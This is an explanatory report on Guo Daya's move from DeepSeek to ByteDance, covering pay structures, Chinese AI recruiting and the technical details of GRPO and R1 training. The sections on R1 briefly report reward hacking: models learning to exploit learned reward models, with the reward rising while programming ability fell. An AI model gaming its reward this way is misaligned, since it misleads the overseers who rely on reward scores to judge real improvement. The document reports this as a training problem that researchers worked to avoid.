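# Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance and the competition for AI researchers among Chinese companies

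## The companies, the research jobs and the way staff are paid

In April 2026 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that Guo Daya, a core researcher on DeepSeek's R1 model, had joined Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model research division. etnet's *抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節* relayed an account from unnamed sources that he could earn several hundred million yuan over four years, or nearly 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year, if the price of his shares kept rising. Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, called the report untrue and said the company had recently hired nobody on such a salary, but that some Seed staff might earn hundreds of millions of yuan over four years if the business did very well.

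A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, such as conversation or programming. Few companies can afford to build one, and those that can hire researchers away from each other. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies in the year to late 2026, according to a count by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tech Planet put the top annual pay packages for specialists at 20 million yuan. The figure for Guo is about five times that, so it is important to know how it was calculated.

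### Five employers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, in 2023. It developed under High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and first took outside investment in June 2026. When R1 made it famous in early 2025, Liang said it had 160 people. It has disclosed no newer figure, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026), but in June 2026 it announced that it would at least double every department. That September it advertised 150 engineering jobs, nearly as many as its whole staff in early 2025.

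ByteDance owns TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. In early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, it set up Seed, which builds the models behind Doubao, the most used AI assistant in China. In 2025 it hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead Seed's foundation research, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. ByteDance's AI budget for 2026 is nearly 160 billion yuan, with more than half for chips and 5 billion for recruiting specialists and funding research, according to Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026).

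Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops its Qwen models in a unit called Tongyi Lab. Much of Qwen's standing abroad comes from its open release. Alibaba has published nearly 400 Qwen models for anyone to download and adapt, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down* (2026). Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical head, resigned in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then told staff that Zhou Jingren would continue to run Tongyi Lab and that a new support group would draw on resources from the whole company, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026).

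*Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, Cheng's adaptation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, put Alibaba's core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people and ByteDance's Seed at close to 2,000. These figures make Qwen look somewhat more efficient than it is, because Seed also works on video, robotics and scientific models. A fairer comparison is with Tongyi Lab as a whole, which has a few hundred people and is still much smaller than Seed.

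Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, calls its models Hunyuan. In December 2025 it hired Yao Shunyu, a specialist in AI agents, from OpenAI and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems that support them, according to *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지… 해외 인재 끌어당기는 中* in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Tencent has since gathered more of its research around him. In March 2026 it broke up the AI Lab it had run since 2016 and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). In July it merged Hunyuan's language department with the department for models that also handle images and sound, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*.

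Xiaomi, which makes phones, household devices and cars, was late to start developing large AI models. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, joined in November 2025 to lead its large-model team, and the first of its open-source MiMo-V2 models followed a month later, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models* (2026). In its March 2026 results filing, Xiaomi described a larger model, MiMo-V2-Pro, with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The only headcount for the team is second-hand. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, a summary of an interview with Luo, gives a figure of about 100 people, of whom 20 to 40 work on the core training process. If that is roughly right, a few dozen people can produce a model of the largest class, and the departure of two or three of them is a serious loss.

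### The work that companies compete for

In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. A full-size run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so a company gets few attempts and must make the most important choices (which text to use, in what proportions, how large a model) before it starts. Mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Tang Daosheng, a senior Tencent executive, admitted in June 2026 that much of the data behind the company's earlier models had not been of high quality, and said that Yao had put a lot of early work into the problem (GMT8 Press, 2026).

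Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, estimated how much text pre-training requires in a December 2026 talk, which IT Home's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) printed in full. By industry guesses, the leading American laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), several times what Chinese companies use. Perhaps half of that is text generated by other models, and to obtain 100 trillion good tokens of this kind, a company might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest. People who have done this before know what to discard. Few places offer that experience, as a recruiter told Tech Planet that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training.

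Post-training is the training a model gets after pre-training, to make it follow instructions, reason or use tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. GRPO, a method Guo helped to develop at DeepSeek, is of this type. It is hard to know why a model got better. Zhu's example was distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. He said a few trillion tokens of good distilled data will raise a model's scores quickly, but the team can then no longer tell whether its own pre-training was any good. A researcher who has taken a model from start to finish without distillation knows things that are mostly missing from published papers.

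Infrastructure engineers write the software that spreads training across thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. They also build the systems for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Tencent's AI Infra department does both, according to The Key Executives. Zhu said that ByteDance's MegaScale system, from 2023, got more than 55% of the theoretical computing capacity out of its chips, at least 1.3 times what the main open-source software of the time achieved. At that ratio, 10,000 chips do the work of 13,000. ByteDance plans to spend more than 80 billion yuan on chips in 2026. An engineer who saved 1% of 80 billion yuan would save 800 million, eight times the yearly pay that LatePost's sources attributed to Guo.

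Companies also poach people in these jobs. In early 2026, Tencent hired people from Seed who worked on training infrastructure, reinforcement learning and visual AI platforms, according to TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026).

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and working loop. Agents and coding go together because an agent does much of its work by writing and running programs, and because a computer can test a program automatically, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward.

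Large Chinese companies were slow to invest in coding models. People close to ByteDance's teams told LatePost that each time the teams trained a coding model in 2025, their superiors said it would be the last, according to Hua (2026) in *Zhang Yiming, faithful, expressive, and elegant*, a column for the business outlet TMTPost. Revenue abroad led the companies to reconsider. Hua cited Claude Code, the coding agent that the American company Anthropic launched in May 2025, which by February 2026 was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. Demand then appeared in China. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became so popular in early 2026 that nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing it. The Chinese start-up Zhipu raised the price of access to its models by 83% in the first quarter, and usage still grew by 400%.

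By June, five of the six Chinese companies examined in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, had openings for work on coding or coding agents. Chang reported in *DeepSeek’s Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market* that DeepSeek was rushing to expand its new Harness team. ByteDance has since set up a separate post-training department for agents, according to TechNode.

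The experience that earns researchers high pay has little to do with length of service. Guo finished his doctorate only in 2023, and rivals wanted him for his part in successful models. Public job postings mostly fill junior positions, and in these Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years of prior work, compared with 5.5 for American ones. (Among postings that state a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4.) DeepSeek's Liang has said that he hires on ability, and Xiaomi's MiMo team has an average age of 25, according to Park and Baptista, in *Xiaomi's Lei Jun Quadruples AI Budget to $8.7 Billion*.

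Chinese companies also look for AI researchers in the United States. Three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the US to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to Segye Ilbo.

### Cash, options and vesting

According to Li, Seed staff receive cash and two kinds of options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. The employee makes money only if the share is worth more than the exercise price by then. Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own what the company has promised, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part.

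Suppose that a researcher earns 1 million yuan a year in cash and gets 40,000 options with an exercise price of 100 yuan, of which 10,000 vest each year. The outcome after four years depends almost wholly on the share price:

| Share price after four years | Gain per option | Gain on all 40,000 | Average yearly pay, cash included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 yuan | 150 yuan | 6 million yuan | 2.5 million yuan |
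| 130 yuan | 30 yuan | 1.2 million yuan | 1.3 million yuan |
| 90 yuan | nothing | nothing | 1 million yuan |

Every row describes the same contract. A journalist who hears about the first row can accurately report that the researcher may average 2.5 million yuan a year, even though the employer can truthfully deny paying anyone a salary of that size. If the researcher leaves after two years, only 20,000 options have vested, which bring in 600,000 yuan at a share price of 130 yuan.

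Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi trade on a stock exchange, so anyone can look up their share prices. ByteDance and DeepSeek are private. A private company's share price comes from its latest funding round, an occasional buyback or the company's own decision, and staff can usually sell only when the company allows it. A funding round is a weak guide to the value of employees' shares because a few investors buy a small stake, often with protections that employees do not get. ByteDance's awards are harder still to value because they include Doubao shares, which are tied to its AI business alone and have an internal price. ByteDance raised that price from $13.08 to $17.02 between April and August 2026, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* (2026).

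For comparison, Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* (2026) cites a start-up founder who said that new PhD graduates from the best laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities can get several million yuan a year in cash, stock and options. Those packages carry the same uncertainty.

### How the news gets out

Companies seldom announce such hires and almost never disclose what they pay. The public learns of them from Chinese outlets such as LatePost and 36Kr, which rely on unnamed employees, recruiters and investors. Recode China AI calls LatePost one of the most reliable technology media in China. LatePost's account of Lin's resignation from Alibaba, which Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026) translated, relied on people close to the matter, and 36Kr separately confirmed the date. Reports of pay are less certain than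 reports of resignations, which dozens of colleagues know about. Very few people see a pay contract, and those who do may have reasons to exaggerate the figure.

International media then repeated the story. On 16 April 2026, the day LatePost published its report on Guo, Wang (2026) covered it briefly for Bloomberg in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, warning that the total pay depended on how the stock options were valued. A day later, Yicai Global (2026) published Li's denial without his remark about hundreds of millions over four years, so anyone who read only that item would have thought the matter closed. Li had called the report untrue as a whole but disputed only the pay, which allowed opposite readings. Hua took the denial as indirect confirmation that Guo had joined ByteDance, while Воробьева (2026), in *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ*, a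 Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, noted that nobody had confirmed the move. None of these later items added a new source on the pay, leaving LatePost's and Li's as the only accounts of it.

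## What Guo Daya worked on at DeepSeek

Guo's research is much better documented than his pay. DeepSeek published papers on the models he helped build, and the R1 paper includes a note on who did what. He started with code, then moved on to mathematics and later to reasoning in general, working mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Rivals had good reason to want him, although he did not invent GRPO and his name comes first in R1's author list because of alphabetical order.

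### Models for code

Guo entered Sun Yat-sen University in 2014 and in his final undergraduate year won a place on its joint doctoral programme with Microsoft Research Asia, according to *Why must the big tech companies compete to recruit Guo Daya?* by the Chinese technology column 字母榜精选. Yin Jian of the university and Zhou Ming of Microsoft supervised him. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and then joined DeepSeek. He also won Tencent's advertising algorithm competition every year from 2019 to 2021, according to Tech Buzz China's profile *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026).

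His best-known work as a student was CodeBERT (2020), of which he was joint first author with Feng Zhangyin. It was an early model for both human and programming languages, and could find code from a description or write documentation for it. Code with a matching description is scarce, so CodeBERT could also learn from code alone, by detecting plausible but wrong words that another model had substituted.

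At DeepSeek, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeek-Coder, a family of code models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Earlier code models had mainly learned from individual files, but real programs consist of many files that call one another. The team ordered each project's files so that every file came after the ones it depended on, then joined them into one training text. They also removed duplicates by whole project, because deleting single files would have left projects incomplete.

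The models also had to fill in missing text in the middle of a file, as a programmer's editor requires, besides continuing a text from its end. In a trial on a small model, the team found that training this way on every file made the model best at filling gaps but worst at ordinary completion, so they settled on half the files. Much of the work in these papers consists of choices like this one, which take a few experiments to make but are quick to copy.

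### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, built from one of the code models. Guo was one of four core contributors. The team started from a code model because, in tests on a smaller model, training on code before mathematics gave slightly better results than training on general text first (21.9% against 19.1% on grade-school word problems). They then gathered 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Training on scientific preprints, which other teams commonly used, did not help.

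The lasting part of the paper was GRPO. Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge whether an answer was better than expected. The earlier standard method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017), uses a second network, called a value network or critic, to read an unfinished answer and predict the reward it will eventually earn. Training then favours words that were followed by a higher reward than predicted. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because a long answer may begin with a mistake that the model later corrects. GRPO removes the critic and instead compares several answers to the same question.

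For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$. A fixed rule or a reward model (a model that scores answers) gives each of them a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to increase the following quantity, given here in the form used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

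$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the updated model's probability of writing the answer divided by the old model's. Multiplying it by the advantage favours changes that make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip keeps the model from changing too much in response to one batch. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, the clipped term stops increasing once a good answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises differences from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning.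 The penalty is zero where the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

Suppose that the model writes eight answers and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

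| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

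The main argument for GRPO over PPO is that it uses fewer computing resources. When DeepSeek later compared the two methods on competition mathematics, PPO did much worse at a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after tuning. The gain in the original paper was also modest. With 64 answers to each question, GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

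*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, June 2024) used GRPO on a code model with 236 billion parameters. Some training problems came with too few tests to catch a faulty program, so the team trained a reward model on the test results and found that it worked clearly better than the raw results. The finished model solved 4 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 2.

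### Training R1-Zero and R1

For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek gave up learned reward models for reasoning problems and went back to fixed rules. In long training runs, a model tends to find answers that score well with the reward model without being any better. Under the fixed rules, a mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, a program had to pass its tests, and the model earned a further reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

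The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. They skipped the usual next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. After step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the scores jumped.

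R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's final score was still about twice that. The model also developed new behaviors without being shown examples of them. Its answers grew longer, it rechecked its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

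Its ability to reason came partly from V3-Base, which DeepSeek acknowledged had been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and therefore not trained on that model's reasoning. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had post-trained. Reinforcement learning evidently adds something of its own, but it improves a strong base model far more.

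R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's results at these stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how well its answers in general conversation compare with another model's.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
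| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1 was barely better at mathematics than R1-Zero, and the extra training stages mostly made it more pleasant to use. R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which appeared after its training, so memorised answers cannot explain much of the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the models for publication in Nature, which is rare for an AI company.

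Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 in total, excluding the pre-training of V3-Base and the experiments on smaller models.

### Later changes to the method

Much stronger models have followed since R1 came out in January 2025, and researchers have changed GRPO many times. ByteDance was among the first to do so. In March 2025, its Seed team and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that plain GRPO, applied to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Others had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and Seed's researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

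They dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. They then made several changes one after another:

- Plain GRPO punished any answer that ran into the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers raised the score to 36%, and a penalty that grew gradually with length later added another three points.
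- The clip was hardest on unusual words. A word with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in one update, so the model soon stopped trying anything new. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 added two points.
- *DeepSeekMath*'s version of the formula averages over the length of each answer, so a word in a long answer counts for less. Giving every word the same weight added one point and made training steadier.
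- The last change took the score from 42% to 50%. The team discarded questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, and drew new ones until the batch was full. These are the questions from which GRPO learns nothing, and they become more common as the model improves.

The size of each gain depends partly on the order of the changes, but together the changes beat DeepSeek's result with half the training steps. ByteDance also released its code and its set of 17,000 problems.

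Alibaba's Qwen team published its own variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, in July 2025, with Lin Junyang among the authors. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), a paper on training agents, cites both this variant and DAPO. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) is about other ways to measure drift from the reference model.

GRPO is difficult to use for training agents because it normally gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes 50 searches and finds the answer on the last one, the 49 useless searches get as much credit as the successful one. Feng, Xue and colleagues tried to solve this by forming smaller groups inside the main group. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites this approach and a version for longer tasks. Training can also break down altogether, which is the subject of *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse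 in Agent Search* (2025).

字母榜精选 argued that Guo would bring ByteDance the industry's most mature experience with GRPO. That would have been a strong reason to hire him in February 2025, but it was a weak one by April 2026, when ByteDance had been working on its own version of the method for at least a year.

### Who did what

Guo is one of 18 core contributors to the R1 paper, out of nearly 200 authors, which is a real distinction. Tech Buzz China lists him as first author, and his name comes first, but DeepSeek sorted the authors by role and then alphabetically by first name, which puts Daya Guo just before Dejian Yang. His position therefore doesn't show that he did the largest share of the work, although it would in most machine-learning papers.

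*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published in September 2025, kept the same author order, so other researchers cite it under Guo's name. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia instead attributed the work to Zhen Zhang, the last author listed, and colleagues. The corresponding author in the paper's supplementary information is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

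Author order also calls for caution on his other papers. Guo is listed first on *DeepSeek-Coder*, but he and Qihao Zhu were the two core contributors, again in alphabetical order. He is listed last on *DeepSeekMath*, though he was a core contributor to that paper too.

According to the contribution note in *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and Peiyi Wang jointly demonstrated the paper's central finding, that rewarding only the final result leads a model to develop long chains of reasoning. They also contributed equally to R1-Zero. Guo worked on keeping reinforcement learning stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and was one of three people who oversaw the final training phase.

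Junxiao Song, not Guo, proposed GRPO. Song also wrote the first implementation and introduced the fixed rules for rewarding mathematics, and Wang and Runxin Xu refined the method. Song's doctoral supervisor had already named him as its originator in January 2025 (Palomar (2025), in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*). The supervisor is not a neutral source, but his account agrees with DeepSeek's. Guo was a core contributor to the paper that introduced GRPO, so he probably had some part in its development, but the note does not credit him with any specific part. Press accounts can give the impression that he invented it. 字母榜精选, for example, did not call him the inventor but explained GRPO at length in the middle of a list of his achievements.

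The column also claimed that DeepSeek's breakthrough would have been impossible without him, and that he had contributed far more than Liang, or than Luo Fuli, who had left DeepSeek before him. Part of its evidence was his citation count, which it put at over 37,000. (Tech Buzz China gives "over 3,800", almost certainly a slip, as the column counts 5,182 for *DeepSeekMath* alone.) But every author of a paper gets credit for all its citations, so the R1 paper adds as much to a minor contributor's total as to a major contributor's.

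The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers, while 字母榜精选 found that no more than 20 names kept recurring. Guo belonged to this small core, and he and Wang had the best claim to credit for R1-Zero.

### What the papers left out

A rival could learn a lot from the papers for free. The formula for GRPO had been public since February 2024, and the R1 paper set out the reward rules and the order of the training stages. DeepSeek also described some of its failures. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and harder to check. It also tried the kind of tree search used in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's successful Go program, but found that text has far too many possible ways to continue. A later, expanded version of the paper added that early attempts with smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed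 on AIME because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

In March 2025, Seed's researchers, working from *DeepSeekMath* and the original R1 paper, got 30% compared with DeepSeek's 47%, and that gap is the best available measure of what the papers left out.

One of the missing pieces was probably the clip setting. DeepSeek disclosed in a January 2026 revision of the paper that it had set the clip parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. This lets a good answer become up to eleven times as likely before the clip takes effect, compared with 1.2 times at the usual setting. The disclosure credits Zhibin Gou with the idea. Seed's team had independently found that the usual limit was too low and raised theirs to 1.28. Anyone who had worked on R1 could have told them in a sentence that much higher values were worth trying.

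Other details are still easy to misread. DeepSeek's list of settings gives V3-Base as the starting point for the fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, which means that the team went back to the base model and used the earlier stages mainly to produce data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, instead describes this fine-tuning as a continuation from the previous stage, so a team copying R1 from the survey would have built a different model.

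The same goes for data. DeepSeek released the models but not the training data, which it reported included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming competition problems. For competition problems without public test cases, it had an earlier model write programs that generated them. The team discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then selected those that faulty solutions failed. The paper describes this procedure in two paragraphs, but someone who has done it also knows which kinds of problem the filtering misses and how many bad tests a training run can tolerate.

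Debugging also takes experience. In R1's final round, DeepSeek used reward models for general conversation only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to exploit them. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. This is hard to spot early because the rising reward looks like progress. The note credits Guo, in a single sentence, with helping to make mixture-of-experts training stable, but doesn't explain what he did.

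Experience of this kind saves time more than money. Ten abandoned training runs like R1-Zero's would cost about $2 million in chip rental, which is little for a company of ByteDance's size, but running them one after another would take nearly three months.

What Guo knew about training R1 in January 2025 also cannot have been much use to ByteDance by April 2026, because such knowledge goes out of date. Eight weeks after R1's release, ByteDance's Seed team beat DeepSeek's result on the 32-billion-parameter model without hiring him, and then published its method.

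In the R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had hardly used reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long, and that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. Software engineering and tool use are central to agents, which Guo reportedly works on at Seed, according to Tech Buzz China. If he spent his last year at DeepSeek on those problems, he would have learned things that a reader of these papers could not.

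## Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance

DeepSeek has confirmed that Guo left. Its report on the V4 model, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has an author list that marks everyone who has left the team with an asterisk, including Guo. On 28 April 2026, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* that ten of the nearly 300 names were marked.

Guo's destination is less certain, because neither he nor ByteDance has publicly confirmed the move and the reports of it rely on unnamed sources. The reports are credible, though, and he very probably joined Seed. His work there is unknown.

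### The order of events

Most of the detail comes from LatePost's article of 16 April 2026, which two Chinese columns relay at length. Hua wrote one the same day. The other, *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* by 超聚焦 (2026), appeared on TMTPost in October and adds what other outlets had reported by then. Two more accounts date from around March, before reporters knew where Guo was going: the column by 字母榜精选 and LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a long article about the company.

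| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025, perhaps October | Guo thinks about leaving DeepSeek | 超聚焦 and Hua, both from LatePost |
| March 2026 | He leaves | 超聚焦, from LatePost; 字母榜精选 and LabIndex reported the departure at about that time |
| Around his departure | Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approach him, and Alibaba offers him the leadership of post-training | etnet, Hua and 超聚焦 |
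| 16 April | LatePost reports that he has joined Seed to work on agents; Li Liang disputes the pay that evening | Hua, etnet |
| Later in April | The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, confirms the hire through several sources | 超聚焦, who gives only the month |

The two columns disagree about when the three companies approached Guo. Hua says they contacted him after he had left, but 超聚焦 says they courted him while he was still making up his mind. Hua's account is probably more reliable because it was written six months earlier, soon after LatePost's article. If so, Guo was not poached in the strict sense, since he had been planning to leave for about five months before the offers arrived, and competition among the big companies determined only where he went.

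He spent at least part of those five months on V4, since DeepSeek lists him among its contributors. The model was late. LabIndex says DeepSeek gave a small version to open-source developers around January so they could prepare their software for it, and that the optimistic release date was mid-February. Guo may have stayed to finish the work, although no source says this.

Guo helped to build V4, so its quality is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek manages without him. 字母榜精选 had proposed V4 as a test of how much his departure would hurt the company, saying that success would mean DeepSeek had found a replacement, while further delay or weak programming ability would show the damage. Later models are a fairer test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) no longer lists him.

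Junxiao Song, who worked on R1 and proposed GRPO, appears in the V4 list without the asterisk that marks people who have left, and so was still at DeepSeek that spring. ByteDance therefore seems to have hired one of the people who made GRPO work on a large model, but not its originator.

### The competing offers

In March, Guo was rumoured to be joining either Baidu or ByteDance. 字母榜精选 thought Baidu needed him more, because it had taken from November 2024 to March 2026 to release a new main version of its coding tool. The columns and etnet later named only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as the companies that approached him.

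Alibaba's reported offer is plausible. According to 字母榜精选, the Qwen team had lost its technical lead, Lin Junyang, its head of post-training, Yu Bowen, and its head of code models, Hui Binyuan. This left Alibaba with a vacancy in the kind of work Guo had done on R1. Alibaba's chief executive also told investors on 19 March that the first task of the division responsible for Qwen was to build the most intelligent model.

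The only evidence for the offer comes from LatePost's unnamed sources. Anyone close to Guo or ByteDance had a reason to mention it, because an offer from a rival makes a recruit look more valuable. None of the accounts includes a comment from Alibaba.

No one has reported what Tencent proposed. It had already recruited from DeepSeek in late 2025, when Yao Shunyu hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, according to LabIndex.

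The job Guo took at Seed was, on paper, smaller than the one at Alibaba. 超聚焦, citing press reports, describes him as one of the people in charge of agents, at grade L8 on ByteDance's internal scale. Tech Buzz China gives the same position and grade, also as unconfirmed. At Alibaba he would have run all of post-training, which covers conversation and instruction-following as well as agents. If both descriptions are right, he gave up a broader, more senior job for one focused on agents, which fits the motive LatePost's sources gave.

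### The reported motive

etnet put the choice of ByteDance down mainly to a closer match in research direction. The two columns go further back and give a reason for leaving DeepSeek as well. Guo thought that agents were the next important direction, DeepSeek did not give them high priority, and ByteDance was willing to fund the work properly.

DeepSeek's organisation at the time supports this. According to LabIndex, its research team had a little over 100 people in three main groups, for model architecture, infrastructure and data, with none for agents. Since early 2025, three Chinese rivals had released model versions aimed at agents and coding: five from Zhipu, four from MiniMax and three from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. DeepSeek had moved more slowly, and its V3.2 ranked only twelfth among models used with the OpenClaw agent on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

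But an earlier report suggests that agents did matter to DeepSeek. In 2025, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Liang Wenfeng was pushing his team to launch a model with more advanced agent features in the fourth quarter, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Reported to Launch AI Agent by Year-End*. In that same quarter, by Hua's account, Guo was planning to leave because agents mattered too little there.

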